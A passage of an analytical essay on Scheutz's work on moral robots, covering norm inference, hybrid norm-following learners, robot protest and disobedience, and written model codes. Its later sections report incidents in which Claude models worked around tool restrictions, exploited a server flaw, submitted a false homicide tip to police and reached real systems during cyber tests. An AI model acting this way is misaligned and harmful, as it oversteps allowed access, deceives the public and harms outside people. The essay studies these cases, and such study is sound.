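Kasenberg and colleagues expect supporters of inverse reinforcement learning to answer that designers can add the missing information, such as the patient's current preference, to the state. They accept that this would work in their example, but reply that designers cannot know in advance which parts of the past a new norm will make relevant, and that knowing this is almost the same as knowing the norm. If designers include the whole past instead, the agent never meets the same state twice and has nothing to generalise from.

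The reply is fair for norms that nobody has thought of, but it exaggerates the difficulty. A designer who knows only that instructions matter could have a robot store the last instruction from each person, which would serve many different norms. Kasenberg and colleagues also concede that a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, could in principle learn what to remember. They object that people could not easily interpret such a network, but this does not show that it could not learn the norm.

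### Norm inference

Their alternative is norm inference, a search for an explicit logical rule that explains the demonstrations. The rules are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as G ("now and always"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until") to ordinary logic. For example, part of the consent norm is G(consent → (X care) U withdrawal), which means that whenever the patient consents, the robot gives care at each step until the patient withdraws consent.

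For each candidate rule, the program estimates roughly how many time steps one would have to delete from the agent's history for the rest to obey the rule. It scores the rule by subtracting the number for random behaviour from the number for the demonstrations. A good rule has a very negative score, because the demonstrators obey it and a random agent would not. A rule that nobody could break scores zero. The program also favours short rules. To plan with a rule, it turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks exactly as much of the past as the rule requires, and adds the automaton's state to the state of the world. Norm inference therefore also solves the memory problem by adding to the state, but the program determines what to add.

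Kasenberg and colleagues did not run norm inference on the consent task. They say norm inference could find the norm in principle, but searching through logical formulas would take a long time. Someone must also supply the basic propositions, such as "consent given".

In the reverse test, norm inference had to learn from an agent that followed no norm. The agent moved around a 4 by 4 grid where each cell had a random reward. Over 50 trials, norm inference often produced a policy that earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. This is encouraging, but the task was easy because the best behaviour in such a grid is usually to head for a good cell and stay near it, which a short rule can describe.

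Programs that follow explicit norms also need numbers. When norms conflict, Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains*, gives each norm a weight and has the agent minimise the weighted sum of violation costs. He also describes a program that estimates these weights from behaviour. His approach is close to the fourth repair in Scheutz's chapter, but it assigns costs to breaking norms instead of moral values to outcomes.

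### Later programs from Scheutz's group

In 2017 Arnold and colleagues had already proposed a hybrid, in which an agent learns from rewards but chooses only among the actions that best satisfy its norms. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little built such a program, which also learns the norms from demonstrations, and tested it in a simulated supermarket. If all demonstrators take the same action in a state, the program treats that action as obligatory. If they differ, it treats each action they took as permitted. It treats all other actions in that state as forbidden.

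After 1,000 demonstrations of fetching a shopping basket, the program had found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 positions where it had to choose. It completed the task almost every time from the start of training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. An inverse reinforcement learning program recovered a reward function similar to the demonstrator's, but took about 50 hours to train.

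The comparison with the ordinary learner is uneven because that learner had no demonstrations to copy. The demonstrations themselves came from an ordinary learner that had finished its training, with penalties for breaking norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that many of the "obligations" are just efficient routes through the shop. The program commits no violations because it only copies good behaviour in a world where every action succeeds. If chance took it to a position that no demonstrator had visited, it would have no guidance. This is a serious gap for Scheutz, whose argument for explicit norms begins with situations nobody foresaw.

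Following a norm also requires more than obeying its wording. In *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, Arnold and Scheutz (2023) argue that a rigid interpretation often misses a norm's purpose, and that neither logical nor data-driven programs had dealt with this problem. They use the point against reinforcement learning and recommend combining data with common-sense inference. The objection applies equally to a program that treats whatever it has seen people do as obligatory.

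### Recent hybrids from other groups

Other researchers have since combined explicit norms with learning from rewards. Rewarding obedience can encourage unwanted behaviour. AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car also satisfies this rule when there are no pedestrians, so a car that earns a reward whenever it satisfies the rule may learn to dawdle on empty roads. Punishing violations instead avoids this problem.

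Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, apply this remedy to the video game Pac-Man. They use neural networks because earlier methods suited only small worlds. They also drop the strict ranking of norms, because an agent with such a ranking may ignore its other norms and its task to slightly reduce the risk of breaking the top norm when some risk is always present.

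#### Reasons and rewards on a bridge

Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, compares an agent that reasons from norms with one that learns from rewards alone. Each has to deliver a package across a bridge without pushing anyone off, and to rescue people who fall into the water. A "moral judge", here a program, corrects the reason-based agent. From these corrections, the agent learns that a person on the bridge is a reason not to push, that a person in the water is a reason to rescue, and that rescue comes first. Separate neural networks then carry out the delivery and the rescue and block dangerous moves on the bridge.

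Over 1,000 runs on the main map, both agents delivered the package every time and rescued someone in every run where a person fell in. The reason-based agent also pushed people off the bridge 44 times, always because its two duties conflicted and it put the rescue first. The reward-trained agent pushed nobody, because it had learned that there was time to wait for the bridge to clear. The reason-based agent could not take this into account. When Dargasz made drowning much more likely, the reason-based agent kept the same priority, although in 1,000 runs it saved only 413 people and pushed 450 off the bridge.

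The reason-based agent was easier to repair. When Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, both agents did badly. The reason-based agent made 99 rescues in 396 runs with someone in the water, and the other made 61 in 791. Dargasz had to retrain only the first agent's rescue network, but the second needed new reward weights and complete retraining. Explicit reasons also made the agent's priorities easier to see, but they did not make it behave better on the original map or help it find people in a new place.

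#### Written rules and social norms on the road

Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *HAVA*, combine written rules, which the agent may never break, with social norms, which it learns from data and may break with a penalty. The agent has a "reputation" between 0 and 1 that scales its rewards. The reputation falls when the agent breaks a norm and recovers gradually with good behaviour. Varys and colleagues add it to the state, which gives the agent a one-number summary of its past conduct.

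Varys and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car at a busy junction. The drivers it learned from took 217 to 225 time steps to get through, and the hybrid took about 225. A version with only the written rules took about 150, because it accelerated aggressively within the law. A version with only the learned norms took about 160 and drove through without giving way. The result gives qualified support for using both kinds of norm, but the "human" drivers were also simulated, and the hybrid matched them only after the researchers made its reputation recover slowly enough. They had also switched off the simulator's safety rules for the version with only learned norms.

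#### Five designs for a rescue robot

*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, September 2026) compares five designs for a rescue vehicle. The user assigns the vehicle one of five victims, each with a deadline for reaching them. It may meet other victims on the way, and entering a hazard zone breaks a norm. Each design ran on the same 1,000 random maps. The last column gives the share of assigned rescues completed when hazards did not slow the vehicle.

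| Design | Helps others on the way | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned rescues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The three designs that avoid hazards never broke the norm, but the table shows that avoiding hazards led the deontic vehicle to miss almost a fifth of its assigned rescues, while the amoral one missed none. When hazards also caused delays, the amoral vehicle completed only 72.6% of assigned rescues, against 81.3% for the deontic one. The dutiful vehicle, which turns aside for another victim only if it can still reach the assigned one, completed 81.2% and rescued the most people overall.

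These results do not show that utilities fail. The utilitarian vehicle gets 100 points for each person rescued and nothing extra for the one its user assigned, so it is not surprising that it often abandons that person. A designer could change this by adding one term to the formula. The dutiful vehicle also depends on predicting consequences, because it has to estimate whether it will still arrive in time.

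### From toy worlds to real ones

Morally charged situations are much easier to detect in all these simulations than they would be for a robot. The programs receive facts such as "person in the water" or "consent given" directly, or work in worlds so simple that there is little to misread. The designers also chose the norms and the situations in which they apply. Such simulations can show whether a method works as intended under easy conditions, but not how a robot would cope with situations its designers did not foresee.

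The results about agents without memory also do not carry over directly to language models. A language model produces each word from the text that precedes it, which normally includes the earlier conversation. If a patient withdrew consent ten messages ago, the refusal is still part of the input. The three-state proof does not apply while the refusal remains in the input, though the model may overlook it or the conversation may grow too long for the model to take in. The objections about bad examples and hidden reasons do not depend on memory and remain relevant to language models, including those trained on written principles.

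## Experiments with people and the conduct of deployed AI agents

All the programs described so far ran in simulations, but a moral robot would have to work with real people. The last of Scheutz's nine questions is how to find out whether people would accept such a robot. Before he wrote the chapter, his laboratory had begun to study this in experiments with robots, some that disobeyed orders and others that protested.

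### Robots that disobey and protest

Schermerhorn and Scheutz (2009), in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, studied people who worked in a team with a robot that could make and act on some decisions by itself. The participants accepted the robot's independence when it served the team. They also saw the robot more as a team member and found it easier to interact with, although they communicated with it through a very basic graphical and speech interface. The study also found some evidence that the robot's autonomy reduced their mental workload. In the chapter, Scheutz summarizes this experiment and a 2011 follow-up as showing that people accept a robot's disobedience as long as the robot justifies it.

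This is mildly encouraging for the care robot, which would have to justify itself to its supervisor afterwards. But the robot in these experiments disobeyed to serve the team's goal, which the participants shared. A moral refusal is probably harder to accept, because the person giving the order usually wants what the robot refuses to do.

Scheutz's experiments with Gordon Briggs (2012 and 2014) come closer to that situation. They tested whether people would accept a robot's moral objection to an action and hold back from it. The robots protested and displayed distress. Scheutz writes that people who respond this way in effect grant the robot "moral patiency", the status of a being that others can wrong.

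Moral patiency, however, is different from moral competence. The crying doll in Scheutz's chapter makes a toddler cry but has no understanding of right and wrong, and an adult might give way to a robot just because it seems upset. The robot's voice could have a similar effect. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz (2015) noted that the earlier robots had all objected aloud, so people might have been reacting to the speech rather than to the objection and its justification. They compared spoken with written protest and, according to their subtitle, found evidence for the usefulness of "verbal, but not necessarily spoken protest". This makes it less likely that the voice alone was responsible, and it is relevant to current AI agents, many of which communicate mainly in writing.

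None of this shows that a robot reasons well. Participants would have had the same grounds for giving way whether the robot worked out its objection itself or an experimenter secretly triggered it. To learn whether people respond to good reasons, researchers would also have to test bad ones. If people gave way to 80% of both sound and unsound protests, acceptance would be high, but the protests would prevent the same share of good actions as bad ones.

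Scheutz recognizes that people can become too attached to a robot. One of his examples is a care robot built only to help with physical chores, whose owner gradually becomes grateful to it and forms an emotional bond that the robot cannot return. Such an owner might accept the robot's refusal out of affection. For safety, people's ability to tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one matters more than their willingness to accept refusals in general.

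The idea that machines should sometimes disobey has spread beyond Scheutz's group. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) argues that an AI teammate must be able to make decisions suited to the context, including what dog trainers call intelligent disobedience, as when a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. The guide dog is a favourable example because it disobeys by stopping, and if it is wrong, its owner usually loses only a little time. Scheutz's care robot would disobey by giving a drug, so a mistake could be much more serious.

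### Blame and moral judgment

Malle and Scheutz report that people also readily blame a robot for violating a norm if it appears to choose its actions, both in simulated scenarios and when they interact with a real robot. In their view, blame is meant to teach by giving the violator a reason not to repeat the act. It can therefore regulate a robot's behaviour only if the robot can learn from it and take it into account in its next choice. Blaming Scheutz's vacuum robot for the cat's sprained ankle would achieve nothing, and might distract people from the company that designed the robot.

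A robot that blames others must also be able to tell whether they acted intentionally. Malle and Scheutz give the example of Sharon, who takes a T-shirt out of a shop without paying. About 75% of people judge that she did it intentionally. If they learn that she was homeless and needed a shirt, the remaining doubt disappears. If they instead learn that she forgot to take the shirt off in the fitting room, it looks like an accident. Malle and Scheutz wanted a machine to make the same distinctions, and thought it could start with verbal descriptions.

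Today's language models handle descriptions like these easily. But Malle and Scheutz warned that an agent can detect norm violations without being able to apply norms to its own plans. Young children, for example, notice many violations but often have difficulty planning around norms themselves. Malle and Scheutz thought that people might trust a robot that classified violations well to act as a security monitor, but would need more than that to trust it to make decisions on its own.

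### Claude's unintended actions

Language models now work as agents that browse websites, run programs and fill in forms, so their conduct gives some evidence about the difference between judging and acting. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude, the company's language model:

- It exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
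- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around the limits of the tool it had for fetching web pages.

In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

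The clearest violation was a false tip about a homicide. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip to a local police department through a form. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields empty. Few norms are less controversial than the one against giving the police false evidence about a killing. The model faced no dilemma, so it needed to recognise what it was doing and stop, which did not require a sophisticated way of weighing principles.

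Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions, as is standard in such tests.

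These incidents are good evidence for Scheutz's first premise. The testers relied on a precaution that failed, and the model's actions affected people outside the test. At first sight, the incidents also look like failures of perception, since breaking into a simulated computer harms nobody.

Failure to perceive the situation does not fully explain the model's conduct. Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and then ran Claude Mythos 5 from it. Anthropic found that the model acknowledged real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. In Scheutz's terms, it had at least partly detected a morally charged situation, but this did not change its decision enough.

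The models also showed some restraint in the original incidents. They kept to the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide evidence and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic thinks such incidents are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, but unforeseen situations remain a concern, because the testers had not expected Claude to reach real systems.

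### Stating a norm and acting on it

Scheutz wants an agent to use explicit norms when it chooses an action, as DIARC does when it checks for forbidden actions. Claude may not have norms in this sense, even though Anthropic trains it partly on written principles and it can discuss norms at length. A language model may mention a norm in its reasoning and then choose an action without checking whether it is forbidden.

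Malle and Scheutz allow for partial moral competence, such as a capacity for moral judgment but not for moral decision-making. This describes the altered replay fairly well. It would be too harsh a description of Claude in general, since the models' attempts to stop suggest that norms sometimes affect what they do.

A supporter of Scheutz's view could argue that the incidents show why norms belong in the architecture. A check like DIARC's might well have stopped Claude from using a link-shortening service, if the designers had listed that as forbidden. It would have been less useful in the cybersecurity tests. A ban on attacking real systems would have let the attacks through, because the program would have treated the systems as simulated. In the altered replay, the program would also have needed a threshold for how likely real harm must be before the ban applies. A sensible threshold depends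 on how bad the harm would be, so the designers would have to make the kind of estimate that Scheutz considers a weakness of utilities.

### What the incident counts can show

For the September assessment, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so they gave Claude no opportunity to break into anyone's system. The search may also have missed cases. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had overlooked a set that included the fourth incident.

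Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate is uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%. The rate also comes from one model doing one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of how often Claude breaks norms elsewhere.

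These figures can't show whether explicit norms reduce harm, because there is no comparison group. Claude's written principles may have prevented many worse actions or made hardly any difference, and the number of incidents is compatible with both. The altered replay does include a comparison, but Anthropic changed the evidence that the target was real, not the model's norms. A proper test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a particular norm, or with and without a check like DIARC's. It would have to count harm from refusing to act as well as harm from acting, since Scheutz is concerned about both.

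### Two written codes and the care robot

Developers disagree about how much a model should decide for itself. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, relies on the model's judgment where its instructions don't cover a situation. Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Both documents cover AI models in general, not care robots, but Scheutz's robot with the broken connection shows how they differ.

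Under Microsoft's rule, the robot fairly clearly has to withhold the painkiller, because it must consult its supervisor before giving any medication. It can explain this to the patient and keep trying to reach the supervisor, perhaps by telephone, since that would obey the rule. If it can't reach the supervisor, the patient stays in pain, as under DIARC without a moral reasoner. The same rule would have prevented most of the workarounds in Anthropic's October report if the model had followed it.

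OpenAI's approach is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether the instructions cover this case. Read literally, "any medication" includes the painkiller. But whoever wrote the instruction had probably not thought about a failed connection. A model could reasonably conclude either that the supervisor would want the patient to have a harmless drug or that the rule exists to stop machines from making this decision. The outcome depends on the model's judgment, so OpenAI needs its models to have something like the moral competence that Scheutz was asking for.

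Scheutz assumes that the robot knows the drug is harmless, which makes the case for giving it look stronger than it would usually be. A real robot would only believe this, and one purpose of consulting a supervisor is to catch false beliefs. Claude's instructions in the cybersecurity tests contained a similar error, that no real system was within reach. Suppose care robots lose their connection 10,000 times while a patient is asking for a painkiller, and wrongly believe the drug is harmless in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If they always give it, they relieve 9,990 patients and endanger 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the pain is and how dangerous the mistakes are.

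The care provider is better placed than the robot to make that decision, and can make it in advance. For example, it could allow one dose of a named painkiller whenever the supervisor is unreachable. The robot would then have no dilemma under either company's approach. But the provider can write such exceptions only for failures it has anticipated.
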